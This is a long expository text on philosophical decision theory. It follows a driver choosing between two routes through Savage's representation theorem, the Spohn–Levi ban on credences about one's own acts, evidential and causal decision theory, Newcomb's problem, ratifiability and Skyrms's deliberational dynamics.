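Some philosophers have used the theorem to defend probabilism, the thesis that a rational agent's credences obey the rules of probability. They argue that a rational agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, so one can represent her as maximizing expected utility with a single probability function P. They add that this representation is accurate, so P gives her actual credences. It follows that her credences about events are probabilities. To extend this conclusion to all her credences, they must also assume that she has credences only about events.

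That premise looks false. Suppose the driver is 70% confident that she will take *a* and 60% confident that she will take *b* instead. These credences add up to 1.3, which breaks the rules of probability, but she can still rank her acts as Savage's axioms require because neither credence enters the calculation. The same problem affects her credences about outcomes, such as "I will be stuck in traffic this morning." In *s*₁, that sentence is true if she takes *a* and false if she takes *b*, so no set of states corresponds to it.

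A defender of the argument could deny that the agent has any credence about her own act, as Spohn and Levi later did. But then she would have no credence about being stuck in traffic either, and most people on their way to work have one. A more cautious defender could treat P as a partial description of her beliefs, which is reasonable but gives up the general conclusion. Her preferences would then explain her credences about the traffic, while something else would explain her credences about herself. It is unclear why that other factor should not also affect those about the traffic.

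Finer states would help only if each one settled what she does. But states are used to compare *a* with *b* in the same circumstances, which would be impossible if each state settled her choice.

As Karni and colleagues point out, even her credences about the traffic follow from her preferences only if the utility of a consequence is the same in every state, which Savage assumes. Without that assumption, an observer could double the weight of *s*₁, so that the probabilities become 2/3 and 1/3, and halve every utility in *s*₁. A clear run on *b* is then worth 5. Route *a* comes to 1/3 × 12 = 4 and route *b* to 2/3 × 5 = 3.33, which is the same ratio as 6 to 5, and every other pair of acts also keeps its ranking. The observer therefore cannot tell from her choices alone whether her credence in T1 is 1/2 or 2/3.

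The theorem also requires her to rank every function from states to consequences, so she must have preferences she could never act on. Schipper's example has 2⁴ = 16 such functions, and he finds only four of them coherent. State *s*₁ allows only $100 and *s*₄ only $0, so a coherent act can vary only in the other two states. "Receive $100 whatever happens" is not coherent, since nothing she could do would yield $100 in *s*₄. Schipper considers dropping states like *s*₁ and *s*₄, dropping the incoherent acts, and accepting those acts. He concludes that each option limits what choices can reveal about beliefs.

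### States and the observation of choices

Two papers by Gilboa, Minardi, Samuelson and Schmeidler give a reason beyond custom for leaving the act out of the state. In *States and Eventualities*, Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues (2018) argue that theorists should think of a state as an "eventuality", which is implicitly assumed to be independent of the process of observing the agent's preferences.

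The driver's case shows why the assumption matters. Suppose an experimenter wants to find out which route she prefers, so he offers her the choice and watches. If a state resolved all uncertainty, it would also settle how she responds to his offer, so he could not ask which route she would choose in a state in which she takes *a*. "Route *a* is crowded" does not cause this problem, because it can be true whatever he offers and whatever she picks.

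*States and Contingencies* (Gilboa, Minardi and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes states, which resolve all uncertainty, from contingencies, which need not. An observer can, in principle, find out how an agent ranks functions from contingencies to outcomes. Contingencies and states are the same in simple situations, but in harder ones a theorist must give up either observable preferences or states that resolve all uncertainty.

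This is a good reason for an experimenter to leave the driver's act out of the events he offers her bets on. It is less clearly a reason for the driver, who doesn't have to observe her own choices to find out what she thinks about the traffic. She may also have a belief about what she will do even if he can't measure it. The 2018 paper itself says that the distinction between states and eventualities suggests limits on defining mental concepts such as belief by observed choices.

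### Small worlds

Savage meant his theory only for what he called small worlds, and the economist Ken Binmore has argued that Savage's followers forgot this restriction. Binmore (2007), in *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, explains the restriction with two proverbs that Savage quoted, "Look before you leap" and "Cross that bridge when you come to it". In a small world the agent can always look before she leaps, but in a large world she will come to some bridges that she could not have examined in advance.

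Binmore (2017) writes in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory anywhere else. Binmore's explanation is that the axioms require only consistency. An agent starts with gut feelings, works out what she would believe after each thing she might learn, and revises her feelings until everything is consistent. Savage did this himself when he learned that his answers to a problem posed by the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent. In a large world the agent could never finish, because she might learn too many different things.

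The driver's world is very small. She can easily work out what she would do on learning that *a* is crowded, or that *b* is, and she can finish because her own choice is not among the things she might learn. If it were, she could go on revising forever, even in a world this small, since settling on either route would again favour the other.

In *Rational Decisions*, Binmore adds that an agent's beliefs, preferences and view of which acts are feasible should be independent of one another, which would justify leaving acts out of the states. He draws the lesson from Aesop's fox, who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they must be sour. The fox lets what he can do affect what he believes. A driver who became convinced that *a* was clear because she had chosen it would be making a similar mistake.

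The driver with two theories is not engaging in wishful thinking, because her choice is some evidence about what similar people choose, whereas the height of a vine is no evidence about how its grapes taste. Binmore's requirement rules out both inferences, as would Gaifman's later condition that choices be independent of the given world. Binmore's requirement is easy to defend as a rule against wishful thinking, but in her case it rules out an inference that the ordinary rules of probability support. She could satisfy it without ignoring anything if she let a coin decide, because her chance of taking *a* would then be 0.5 under either theory. If she chooses as people like her usually do, she can satisfy it only by ignoring something she believes.

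## 1977: Spohn and Levi deny probabilities to one's own options

Savage's framework does not represent beliefs about one's own choice, but that alone does not make such beliefs irrational. Jeffrey published a rival theory in 1965 that includes them, so excluding them now needed a defence. Spohn (1977) gave one in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, holding that an agent choosing between acts should have no probabilities for those acts. Levi later argued for much the same rule on partly different grounds.

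### Jeffrey turns acts into events

Jeffrey thought that beliefs and desires concern the same things, since a person can both expect rain tomorrow and hope for it. In *The Logic of Decision* he therefore put states, consequences and acts into one collection of propositions. Each has a probability, and each except the impossible one has a value, which he called its desirability. If a proposition A divides into more specific propositions A₁, A₂ and so on, its value is the average of theirs, weighted by their probabilities given A:

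U(A) = Σ P(Aᵢ|A) × U(Aᵢ).

The agent then picks the act with the highest value. This is evidential decision theory, the rule that weighs outcomes by their probability conditional on the act. Savage could not have stated it, because his framework has no probabilities of states conditional on acts (Skyrms 1990, *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*).

For the driver, the probability of T1 is 9/11 given *a* and 1/9 given *b*, so

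U(*a*) = 9/11 × 0 + 2/11 × 12 = 2.18

U(*b*) = 1/9 × 10 + 8/9 × 0 = 1.11.

She takes *a*, as she would under Savage's rule, but both routes are now worth much less than 6 and 5, because taking a route is evidence that it is jammed.

Her preference also stops reversing, because Jeffrey's rule calculates the value of *b* on the supposition that she takes *b*, and so never uses the 8.18 that once made her switch to it. But she sets off on *a* thinking that *a* is probably jammed and *b* is probably clear, although she knows that her choice doesn't affect either. Complaints about such cases soon led other philosophers to causal decision theory.

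Her act credence does not affect this ranking, but it does affect other values in Jeffrey's framework. The proposition "I take *a* or *b*" has a value of 0.55 × 2.18 + 0.45 × 1.11 = 1.7. If her act credence for *a* were 0.9, the value would be about 2.07. Jeffrey's theory thus requires her to have a probability for each route, even though she can choose between them without one.

### Spohn's principle

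Spohn holds that an adequate decision model "must not explicitly or implicitly contain any subjective probabilities for acts". The only exceptions he considers are trivial, such as the probability of 1 that an act has given itself. An act, for Spohn, is something that the agent completely controls in the model. Walking across town can be an act in a model that ignores possible hindrances. If the model includes each step, the agent may have taken some of the steps and still be uncertain of arriving, and then the whole walk no longer counts as an act.

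The word "implicitly" applies to a theory by Duncan Luce and David Krantz, which was meant to be more flexible than Savage's. They define an act as a function on only the states that the act leaves possible. Taking the plane, for example, is not defined on states in which the traveller has a car crash. Spohn objects that the states compatible with an act are exactly those in which the agent performs it, so assigning a probability to that set of states implicitly assigns one to the act. In the driver's case, *a* would be a function defined on the states in which she takes *a*, and that set would have a probability of 0.55.

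Jeffrey's theory explicitly violates the principle by assigning probabilities to acts. Spohn would repair it by removing the probabilities of acts and of everything that depends on the acts. The result is close to a model by Peter Fishburn, which Spohn considers the most natural one available. In it, each act has its own probabilities for the consequences but no probability itself. The driver could still value *a* at 2.18 and *b* at 1.11, but "*a* or *b*" would have no value, a loss that Spohn accepts.

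One of Spohn's arguments for the principle is that act probabilities are useless. How much an agent likes an act depends on what she expects to result from it and how much she would like those results. She chooses the act she likes most, regardless of its probability. The driver would make the same choice with an act credence of 0.55 as with one of 0.99, so nobody could tell from her behavior which she has, and Spohn sees no sense in attributing either to her.

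People talk about the probability of their own acts. Spohn might say that he is very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. He takes such a remark to be about the situations he will face: the temperature probably won't rise above 20 degrees, and nobody is likely to offer him 1,000 marks for wearing shorts. He thinks the remark is out of place once he has to decide whether to wear them. This account works well for the shorts, but it fits the driver's case poorly because the 0.9 in T1 is about people who already face her choice, so it does not express uncertainty about whether the choice will arise.

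### Bets on one's own act

Spohn's other argument starts from the common view that a person's bets reveal her credences. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains has a betting rate of 0.7 for rain, and so a credence of 0.7. Her rate should stay the same if the prize doubles.

Suppose the driver values route *a* at 6 and route *b* at 5, and someone offers to sell her a bet that pays a prize if she takes *b*. If she buys it and takes *b*, she gets 5 plus the prize minus the price. This is better than taking *a* without a bet if the prize exceeds the price by more than 1.

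| Prize if she takes *b* | Worth buying at any price below | Apparent betting rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| 6 | 5 | 5/6 |
| 100 | 99 | 0.99 |

The rate rises from 2/3 to 0.99 across the rows, although her expectations stay the same. The rate depends on how much money she needs to make *b* worth taking, and it doesn't measure any belief. Spohn concludes that she has no probability for *b*.

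Rabinowicz points out that this argument tacitly assumes the driver is certain to take *b* once she has bought the bet. She could buy the bet and still not take *b*. Suppose she is only 80% sure that she would follow through, and the bet pays 3 and costs 1.90. Buying it is then worth 0.8 × 6.1 + 0.2 × 4.1 = 5.7, which is less than the 6 she can get by ignoring it. To be certain of following through, she would have to be certain of her own rationality. But an agent who is certain of that and can work out which act is rational is also certain what she will do, which even the weak thesis rules out.

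Rabinowicz then repairs the argument. It needs only the premise that the offer makes the driver think *b* more probable than before, because an offer that changes a credence cannot also measure it. He accepts that she therefore has no betting rate for *b* while she is choosing, but he concludes that credences are not always betting rates, rather than that she has no credence. Hájek agrees and gives an example. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying. The bet would ruin his confidence, but he is confident without it. This seems the better conclusion, since a bet that affects the outcome it is about is a bad measure of credence, whether the outcome is falling asleep or choosing a route.

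Rabinowicz also describes a wager that would not interfere. The driver agrees on a price for a bet on *a* without knowing whether she will have to buy the bet or sell it. If the prize is 10 and her act credence for *a* is 0.55, then at a price of 5 buying is worth 0.5 to her and selling is worth −0.5. If she has no idea which she will have to do, and judges the agreement by the worse of the two, she accepts only at 5.5, where both are worth zero, so the price reveals her credence. Rabinowicz admits that such complete ignorance is rare, and that any suspicion about which side she will be on would give her a motive to take one of the routes. The wager connects act credences with bets in principle, but nobody could use it to measure them. The method also depends on a disputed rule for choosing under ignorance, and Levi's own rule would have her refuse the agreement.

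### Levi on choices that rule nothing out

Levi published his version of the argument from 1989 onwards, and credits Spohn and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld with pushing him to the conclusion. His bet is on the act that the agent prefers. In the driver's case, she can buy a bet that pays 10 if she takes *a*. She then has four options, because she can take either route with or without the bet. Taking *a* with the bet is worth 6 + 10 minus the price, which is at least as good as taking *a* without it at any price up to 10. Her betting rate for *a* is therefore 1.

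If her betting rate is her credence, she is certain that she will take *a*. Then *b* is no longer a serious possibility, so Levi does not count it as an option for her. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so only the best acts remain available. A rule to choose the best available act would then never exclude any available act. Levi wants the rule to exclude some at least sometimes, so he denies that she has credences about her options.

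Rabinowicz replies that the driver may be willing to take *a* together with the bet but not the bet on its own. He compares her to a motorist behind a slow vehicle who is willing to change lanes and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he isn't sure he will change lanes. Levi answers in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* that the driver in his example has no such doubt, because she chooses the route and the bet together and believes that whatever she chooses will happen. If she considered the bet on its own, she would no longer be choosing a route, and she could then have a credence about which route she will take.

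Levi is right about his example, but his answer weakens the argument. If the driver chooses the route and the bet together, the price she will pay reflects how much she likes the combination, so there is little reason to treat it as a degree of belief. Levi partly concedes this. He says that his argument always depended on equating credences with betting rates, and that an agent can coherently have credences about her options. But he considers such credences a "useless epiphenomenon", a by-product with no effect on deliberation. By 2007 he and Rabinowicz therefore agreed that betting rates do not reveal an agent's beliefs about her present options, but they still disagreed about whether there was any point in having those beliefs.

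Hájek rejects other steps in Levi's argument. A driver can be certain that she will choose rationally without being certain that she will take *a*, because she may not yet have worked out that *a* is worth 6 and *b* only 5. She may also reasonably doubt that she is rational. Being certain that she won't take *b* does not make her unable to take it. In Hájek's clearest counterexample, she decides between two equally good routes by tossing a coin she knows to be fair, so she ought to have a credence of 1/2 in taking each.

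### Whether an idle credence should go

The uselessness argument does not depend on betting, and Rabinowicz answers it separately. He says there is no reason to drop a useless act credence unless it does harm. Act credences may also be useful, since an agent can save time by giving little thought to an option that looks unattractive and that she is unlikely to choose. Changes in act credences also help explain why people waver, as the driver did when leaning towards either route made the other look better. Spohn told Rabinowicz privately that the last two replies treat decision theory as a theory of how people deliberate, and he thinks it is entirely inadequate for that.

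According to Hájek, the main purpose of a credence is to represent uncertainty, whether or not a decision depends on it. He borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott, who notes that people also have preferences between events they can't control, although Savage's theory doesn't use these preferences.

Spohn, in *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, has restated his principle mainly as a matter of parsimony. He knows of no decision rule that uses the probabilities of the acts it ranks. An agent who has found the best act can easily predict that she will perform it, but the prediction follows from her decision and adds nothing to it. The principle covers only the acts she is deciding on now, not deliberate randomizing or acts she may be too weak-willed to carry out. This is more modest than his position in 1977, when he thought almost anyone would find it absurd to have probabilities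 for things under one's own control.

Even this modest version is doubtful for the driver, because her 0.55 came from her theories and not from a decision. And if she calculates with her credence in T1, as she did when she valued the routes at 6 and 5, her act credence affects the calculation, because the two credences determine each other.

### The ban spreads to the driver's theories

Her credence in T1 is the average of 9/11 and 1/9, weighted by her probabilities for the two acts, which simplifies to

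P(T1) = 1/9 + (70/99) × P(*a*).

The table shows how this affects a driver who ranks the routes by her present credence in T1, without supposing that she takes either.

| P(*a*) | P(T1) | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10.67 | 1.11 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.75 | 3.03 | 7.47 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 2.18 | 8.18 |

The equation can also be solved for P(*a*), which equals (P(T1) − 1/9) ÷ (70/99). A credence of 0.5 in T1, for example, gives P(*a*) = 0.55. So if she is not allowed to have a probability for *a*, she is not allowed to have one for T1 either.

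Spohn derived the general form of this result himself. If an event's probability given an act differs from its probability given that the act is not performed, then the event's unconditional probability fixes the probability of the act. He concluded that a decision model may give an event an unconditional probability only if the agent considers the event independent of her acts. Jeffrey described the same connection in *Probability Kinematics and Causality* without objecting to it. He considered a player in a prisoner's dilemma whose probabilities for causal hypotheses change with her probability of cooperating, because her cooperating would be evidence about those hypotheses.

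The ban rules out much more than a credence in T1. If the neighbour's choice depends only on which theory is true, the probability that he takes *a* is 0.2 + 0.7 × P(T1), or about 0.28 + 0.49 × P(*a*), so the driver can't have a credence about his route. She can't have one about whether the radio will report a jam either. If she is a traffic engineer who has studied T1 and T2 for years and considers the evidence evenly balanced, she must give up that opinion every morning while she decides how to drive to work.

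Hájek uses a similar point against the claim that act credences are useless. Causal decision theory relies on the agent's credences about how outcomes depend on her acts. If her act is evidence about that dependence, she cannot have those credences without act credences, so she cannot use the theory to evaluate each act. This applies to the driver, because T1 and T2 are hypotheses about how outcomes depend on the driver's act, and that act is evidence about them.

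A driver who obeys the ban still knows that P(T1) must lie between 1/9 and 9/11, whatever P(*a*) is. But within that range, the value of *a* could be anywhere from 2.18 to 10.67 and the value of *b* anywhere from 1.11 to 8.18, so the range does not determine which act is better. She could instead use only the probabilities conditional on each act, as in Spohn's repaired version of Jeffrey's theory, and get 2.18 for *a* and 1.11 for *b*.

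She calculated 9/11 and 1/9 from her credence of 0.5 in T1 and the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 that the theories give to *a*. The ban rules out the 0.5. Taken literally, Spohn's principle also rules out the 0.9 and 0.2, since they are nontrivial conditional probabilities of an act. Rabinowicz reads the strong thesis as banning only unconditional probabilities of acts, which would let her keep the 0.9 and 0.2. But without the 0.5, she cannot calculate the probability of a theory given her act from the probability of her act given the theory.

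Levi makes the same point about Newcomb's problem in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. From the story, the agent knows how probable each choice is given each prediction. To work out how probable each prediction is given a choice, she also needs unconditional probabilities for the predictions, and these imply probabilities for her choices. Levi concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems and so support neither Jeffrey's theory nor causal decision theory. If he is right, the driver doesn't face a proper decision problem either. That is harder to accept, because her case involves no strange predictor, only a choice of route and a belief about people like herself.

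The driver could also keep the 0.5 by denying that her act is evidence about the traffic, as Spohn now does. He argues that if an agent's model gives her present acts no probabilities, those acts must also have no causes in the model, and that her act can then be evidence only for its own effects. The driver's route does not affect the traffic, so the routes are again worth 6 and 5.

These two ways of obeying the ban can lead to different choices. Suppose a clear run on *b* were worth 15 instead of 10. If she uses only probabilities conditional on her act, *a* is worth 2.18 and *b* 1.67, so she should take *a*. If she treats the traffic as independent of her act, *a* is worth 6 and *b* 7.5, so she should take *b*. Neither calculation uses a probability for her act, so to decide between them she needs a further argument about whether her choice should count as evidence.

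### Credences that disappear during deliberation

Spohn and Levi both allow an agent to predict choices that she is not yet making. The driver may therefore have a credence at breakfast about which route she will take, and another once she has chosen, but none while she is deciding.

| | Credence that she takes *a* | Credence in T1 |
|---|---|---|
| At breakfast | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| While she is choosing | none | none |
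| After choosing *a* | 1 | 0.82 |

Hájek objects that neither change follows conditionalization, which never removes a credence. The driver cannot use standard conditionalization to regain one either, because the formula for learning that she takes *a* divides by her earlier probability of taking *a*, and she has none. Her credences also violate Bas van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, which requires a present credence to equal the average of the credences one expects to have later. At breakfast her credence in *a* is 0.55, but she knows she will soon have none.

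The loss is hard to explain as a response to evidence. Rabinowicz points out that the agent may still have everything she based her earlier estimate on, and may even remember how she reached it. She learns nothing that undermines it by starting to deliberate. He suggests on behalf of the ban's defenders that the belief might survive in the part of the mind that forms beliefs but be unavailable to the part that makes choices. His colleague Howard Sobel doubted that the belief ever goes away. If someone interrupted a deliberating person to ask what she would probably do, she would find that she already had an opinion. Sobel added that nobody would say the question had created it "except for the sake of maintaining an argument".

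The gap need not prevent the driver from learning, however. At breakfast she is allowed to have all her credences, so she can work out the 9/11 and 1/9 then and keep only those two figures when she starts to choose. Suppose that she then hears the radio report a jam on *a*. The station makes such a report with probability 0.8 if there is a jam and 0.3 if there isn't, whatever she does herself. She can update separately on the supposition of each act:

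P(T1|*a* and the report) = (9/11 × 0.8) / (9/11 × 0.8 + 2/11 × 0.3) = 12/13

P(T1|*b* and the report) = (1/9 × 0.8) / (1/9 × 0.8 + 8/9 × 0.3) = 1/4.

Route *a* is now worth 0.92 and route *b* 2.5, so she takes *b* and ends with a credence of 1/4 in T1. A driver who had kept all her credences would have ended with the same credence, first raising it from 1/2 to 8/11 on hearing the report and then lowering it to 1/4 on taking *b*. Hájek is right that the gap breaks the usual rule, but it has no lasting effect on someone who keeps her conditional credences.

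This arrangement is still odd, because she relies on figures that come from a credence in T1 that she no longer officially has. She must also avoid combining them with the 0.9 and 0.2, because that would restore the credence. If a passenger asked her whether *a* was probably jammed, she could only say that it depended on which way she went, although she knows that her choice has no causal effect on whether it is jammed.

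Hájek has other cases that make the gap look even stranger. Suppose the driver reads descriptions of two people choosing a route and knows that she is one of them, but not which. If she forms a credence about what each will do, one of those credences is about her own choice, and she cannot tell which to give up. To be sure of obeying the ban, she would have to form no credence about either. Or suppose she learns, while still choosing, that the objective chance of her taking *a* is 0.7. By another widely accepted principle, she should adopt that figure as her credence, but the ban forbids it.

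A defender could avoid the first disappearance by extending the ban to future choices, since the driver would have no credence to lose. Rabinowicz says Spohn seems to have considered this in 1978, but Spohn later allowed agents to have probabilities for their future acts. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, also argues that the principle is better read as covering acts the agent can perform now. A ban on predicting future choices would be far more damaging, because people need such predictions to make plans.

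Rabinowicz illustrates this with a two-player game. The first player can stop at once, and then each player gets 9. If he continues, the second player can either stop, which leaves both with nothing, or pass the move back. The first player then chooses between 10 for each and nothing for each. Suppose he is sure the second player will pass the move back, and let *r* be his credence that he himself will then pick the 10. Continuing is worth 10*r* to him, so he should continue only if *r* is above 0.9. He probably thinks it is, since he knows he prefers 10 to nothing. But if he is not allowed a credence about his own last move, he cannot compare continuing with the 9 he would get by stopping.

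## 1978: causal decision theory cuts the act off from its causes

Spohn's principle barred the driver from assigning a probability to her own act, but left open whether she should treat that act as evidence about traffic it cannot affect. Philosophers debated this question mainly through a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

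An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one containing $1,000 and an opaque one containing either $1 million or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses a version in which a predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases has already put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it predicted that she would take only that box.

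Evidential decision theory favours taking one box. Given that choice, the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected payoff is $990,000. The expected payoff from taking both boxes is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000.

But although taking only the opaque box would be evidence that it contains the million, nothing she does now can change its contents. If her credence that it contains the million is *m*, taking it alone is worth 1,000,000*m* and taking both boxes is worth 1,000,000*m* + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever *m* is.

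Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, built a theory on this second argument. They write that a person weighing a decision should ask, for each act, "what would happen if he performed that act". Skyrms, David Lewis and Howard Sobel developed similar theories around the same time. In Lewis's version, the agent divides her belief among dependency hypotheses, each of which specifies how outcomes depend on what she does. *Counterfactual decision theory is causal decision theory* explains that Lewis denied there is always a fact about which outcome an act would have. But he thought there was a fact about the chances of each outcome.

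If K stands for a dependency hypothesis and u(A, K) for the utility that act A would produce if K were true, the value of A is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × u(A, K).

Causal decision theory uses the agent's unconditional credence in each hypothesis, whereas Jeffrey's rule uses her credence given the act. The driver's T1 and T2 can serve as the hypotheses, so her routes are worth 6 and 5, as in Savage's framework.

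In *No Regrets*, Arntzenius (2008) describes causal decision theory as Savage's theory plus advice about which states to use. To show why the advice matters, he imagines a man who is 90% confident that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. If the man uses the two results of the game as his states, the Yankees bet has an expected value of 70 cents and the Red Sox bet −70 cents. If he uses "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet", the Red Sox bet is a dollar better in both states. The driver could make the same mistake with "my route is clear" and "my route is jammed". Route *a* would then look at least as good in both states, even if she were sure it was jammed.

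Critics of causal decision theory point out that people who take one box usually leave with $1 million, while people who take both usually leave with $1,000. Arntzenius replies with a case in which evidential reasoners do predictably worse. Mary bets on the same baseball games, and before each bet a perfect predictor announces whether she will win it. A bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, and a bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, so as an evidential reasoner she backs the Red Sox whichever announcement she hears. She loses 70 cents a game on average, while a causal reasoner keeps backing the Yankees and gains 70 cents.

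In a footnote, Arntzenius assumes that this causal reasoner has no credences about which bet he will take, the same gap in an agent's beliefs that Spohn and Levi had defended. The example depends on this assumption. If the reasoner were sure he would back the Yankees, and then heard that he would lose, he would have to conclude that the Yankees were going to lose, and his own rule would then favour the Red Sox.

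### Choosing as an intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs offer another way to state the theory. A graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. The probability of any complete situation is the product of each variable's probability given its direct causes. An intervention, written do(*a*), sets a variable from outside, which deletes the arrows into it and leaves the rest of the graph unchanged. The philosophers Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour applied this to decision theory by treating a choice as an intervention on one's own act.

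In Newcomb's problem, the agent's disposition influences both her choice and the prediction. An onlooker who sees her take one box learns about her disposition, and so about the prediction. If she supposes that she *sets* her choice to one box, her disposition no longer influences the choice under that supposition, so the choice carries no information about the prediction.

The driver's graph has the same shape. The habits of people in her position, which T1 and T2 describe, influence both her route and the traffic, and the route and the traffic together determine her payoff. An onlooker who sees her take *a* raises his credence in T1 to 9/11, because T1 gave *a* a probability of 0.9 and T2 only 0.2. Under an intervention she takes *a* whichever theory is true, so 1 replaces both figures:

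P(T1|do(*a*)) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.5.

She keeps more of her theories this way than in Savage's framework, where she had to delete what they implied about her. The values 0.9 and 0.2 stay in the graph, and she sets them aside only while she compares the routes.

MacDermott and colleagues note that a randomised trial could in principle measure the effects of interventions. Suppose officials in many towns, half like T1 and half like T2, sent drivers to *a* or *b* by lottery. Half the drivers sent to *a* would be in T1 towns and half in T2 towns, so an onlooker could learn nothing about a town from one driver's route. The assignments would have to come from outside, so that no predictor could foresee them. But the driver chooses her own route, and she believes that people like her choose in certain ways, so the lottery is an imperfect model of her situation.

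Once she has turned onto *a*, she is in the same position as under Savage's rule. She can keep treating the turn as an intervention and learn nothing from it, or she can treat it as evidence and wish she had taken *b*.

### How the act credence returns

Deleting the arrow makes P(T1|do(*a*)) equal to P(T1), which is still the average of 9/11 and 1/9, weighted by her act credences. If her act credence for *a* rises to 0.9, then P(T1), P(T1|do(*a*)) and P(T1|do(*b*)) all rise to 0.75, and *b* becomes the better route. The intervention removes the influence of the act she is *supposing*, but her estimate of what she will actually do still affects P(T1).

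Newcomb's problem hides this, because the extra $1,000 is there whatever the value of *m*. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, Joyce (2012) calls it a historical accident that causal decision theory grew out of Newcomb's problem. He thinks this explains why the theory's supporters often wrote as if only an agent's initial probabilities mattered.

Gibbard and Harper retell a story that shows the difficulty. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death looks surprised and says he is coming for him tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo, where Death finds him and explains that he was surprised to see him in Damascus because he knew their appointment was in Aleppo. Gibbard and Harper then suppose that the man knows how Death works. Death uses an appointment book compiled weeks in advance from highly reliable predictions, and the man will die if and only if the book lists the city where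 he will be.

Suppose the predictions are 99% reliable and the man is 60% confident that he will go to Aleppo. The probability that the book names Aleppo is 0.99 × 0.6 + 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.598, so he has about a 40% chance of surviving in Aleppo and a 60% chance in Damascus. This gives him a reason to stay in Damascus. But once he is more than 50% confident that he will stay, Aleppo looks safer.

An act is ratifiable if no alternative is better, supposing the agent has settled on that act. Jeffrey used ratifiability in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) to defend evidential decision theory in Newcomb's problem. Taking both boxes is ratifiable and taking one is not, because taking both pays $1,000 more whichever act the agent has settled on. Neither city is ratifiable for the man in Damascus, and neither route is ratifiable for the driver, because settling on either one makes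 the other look better.

### Whether to act on the first calculation

She could ignore all this and take *a*, because 6 is more than 5. The philosopher Andy Egan assumed that causal decision theory requires an agent to act on her first calculation, and in 2007 he used this assumption to construct counterexamples to the theory.

In one of Egan's cases, an agent is aiming a gun at a despot. A fifth of the population has a brain lesion that makes people bold enough to shoot but also makes them miss. Among people with the lesion, 80% shoot, compared with 10% of those without it. Joyce gives a hit the value 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. At first the agent thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion, so shooting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. But two-thirds of those who shoot have the lesion, so if she supposes that she will shoot, the value of shooting falls to about −17. Egan thinks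 she clearly shouldn't shoot.

Joyce denies that causal decision theory requires her to. He compares her to a blackjack player who, without looking at her face-down card, calculates whether to ask for another. The calculation may be correct, but she shouldn't act on it when she is free to look at the card first. In his view, an agent should act on her values only once they reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause.

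For the driver, the comparison of 6 with 5 is itself such evidence. If she is free to do what she thinks best, finding that *a* looks better should make her more confident that she will take it. That raises her confidence in T1, and so she considers a jam on *a* more likely.

### Deliberation that comes to rest

Skyrms modelled this feedback in 1990. In each round of the model, as Joyce describes it, the agent first calculates the value of every act from her current credences. She then raises the probability of acts that are better than average, lowers the probability of those that are worse, and adjusts her credences about the world to match.

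One rule for the second step multiplies each act's probability by its value, then divides by the average value of all the acts. (Values must start from zero, as the driver's do.) At the start, her average is 0.55 × 6 + 0.45 × 5 = 5.55, so her new act credence for *a* is 0.55 × 6/5.55, or about 0.595. She keeps P(T1|*a*) at 9/11 and P(T1|*b*) at 1/9, calculates a new credence in T1, and starts the next round.

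| Round | P(*a*) | P(T1) | Value of *a* | Value of *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.550 | 0.500 | 6.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.532 | 5.62 | 5.32 |
| 2 | 0.608 | 0.541 | 5.51 | 5.41 |
| 3 | 0.612 | 0.544 | 5.47 | 5.44 |
| Limit | 0.614 | 0.545 | 5.45 | 5.45 |

She approaches the point where P(*a*) = 43/70, P(T1) = 6/11 and both routes are worth 60/11. There she has no reason to shift her credence further either way. If she had begun with an act credence of 0.9, it would have fallen under the same rule to 0.78, then 0.69, and eventually to 43/70.

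Each time one route looked better, the driver who kept reversing her preference became certain she would take it. Skyrms's agent adjusts her probabilities gradually, so she can settle on values between 0 and 1. Arntzenius uses the theorem behind the 1954 forecasts to show that a resting point always exists if there are finitely many acts and states and the updating rule is continuous.

Arntzenius does not think that a rational person must go through these rounds. He suggests that an ideally rational person is always at a resting point already, and that the rounds only help us see that there is one. Joyce makes a similar remark about perfectly rational agents. Awkwardly, this means that a perfectly rational driver who treats her choice as evidence in the way the table assumes could not be evenly divided between T1 and T2 while choosing, even if the evidence from traffic surveys is evenly balanced.

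### Credences that depend on payoffs

The limit depends on keeping her credences conditional on each act fixed. Arntzenius considers this the natural way to update but does not insist on it. Updating this way also slightly changes what her theories predict about her. By the time P(*a*) reaches 43/70, the probability of *a* given T1 has risen from 0.9 to about 0.92, and given T2 from 0.2 to about 0.25.

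She could instead hold those predictions fixed. Her act credence would then have to equal 0.2 + 0.7 × P(T1), which is about 0.58 when P(T1) is 6/11. It could never exceed 0.9, even if *a* became the better route in every state of the world. Joyce argues that someone cannot see herself as fully free if she knows which act is best but still thinks there is a substantial chance that she will not do it.

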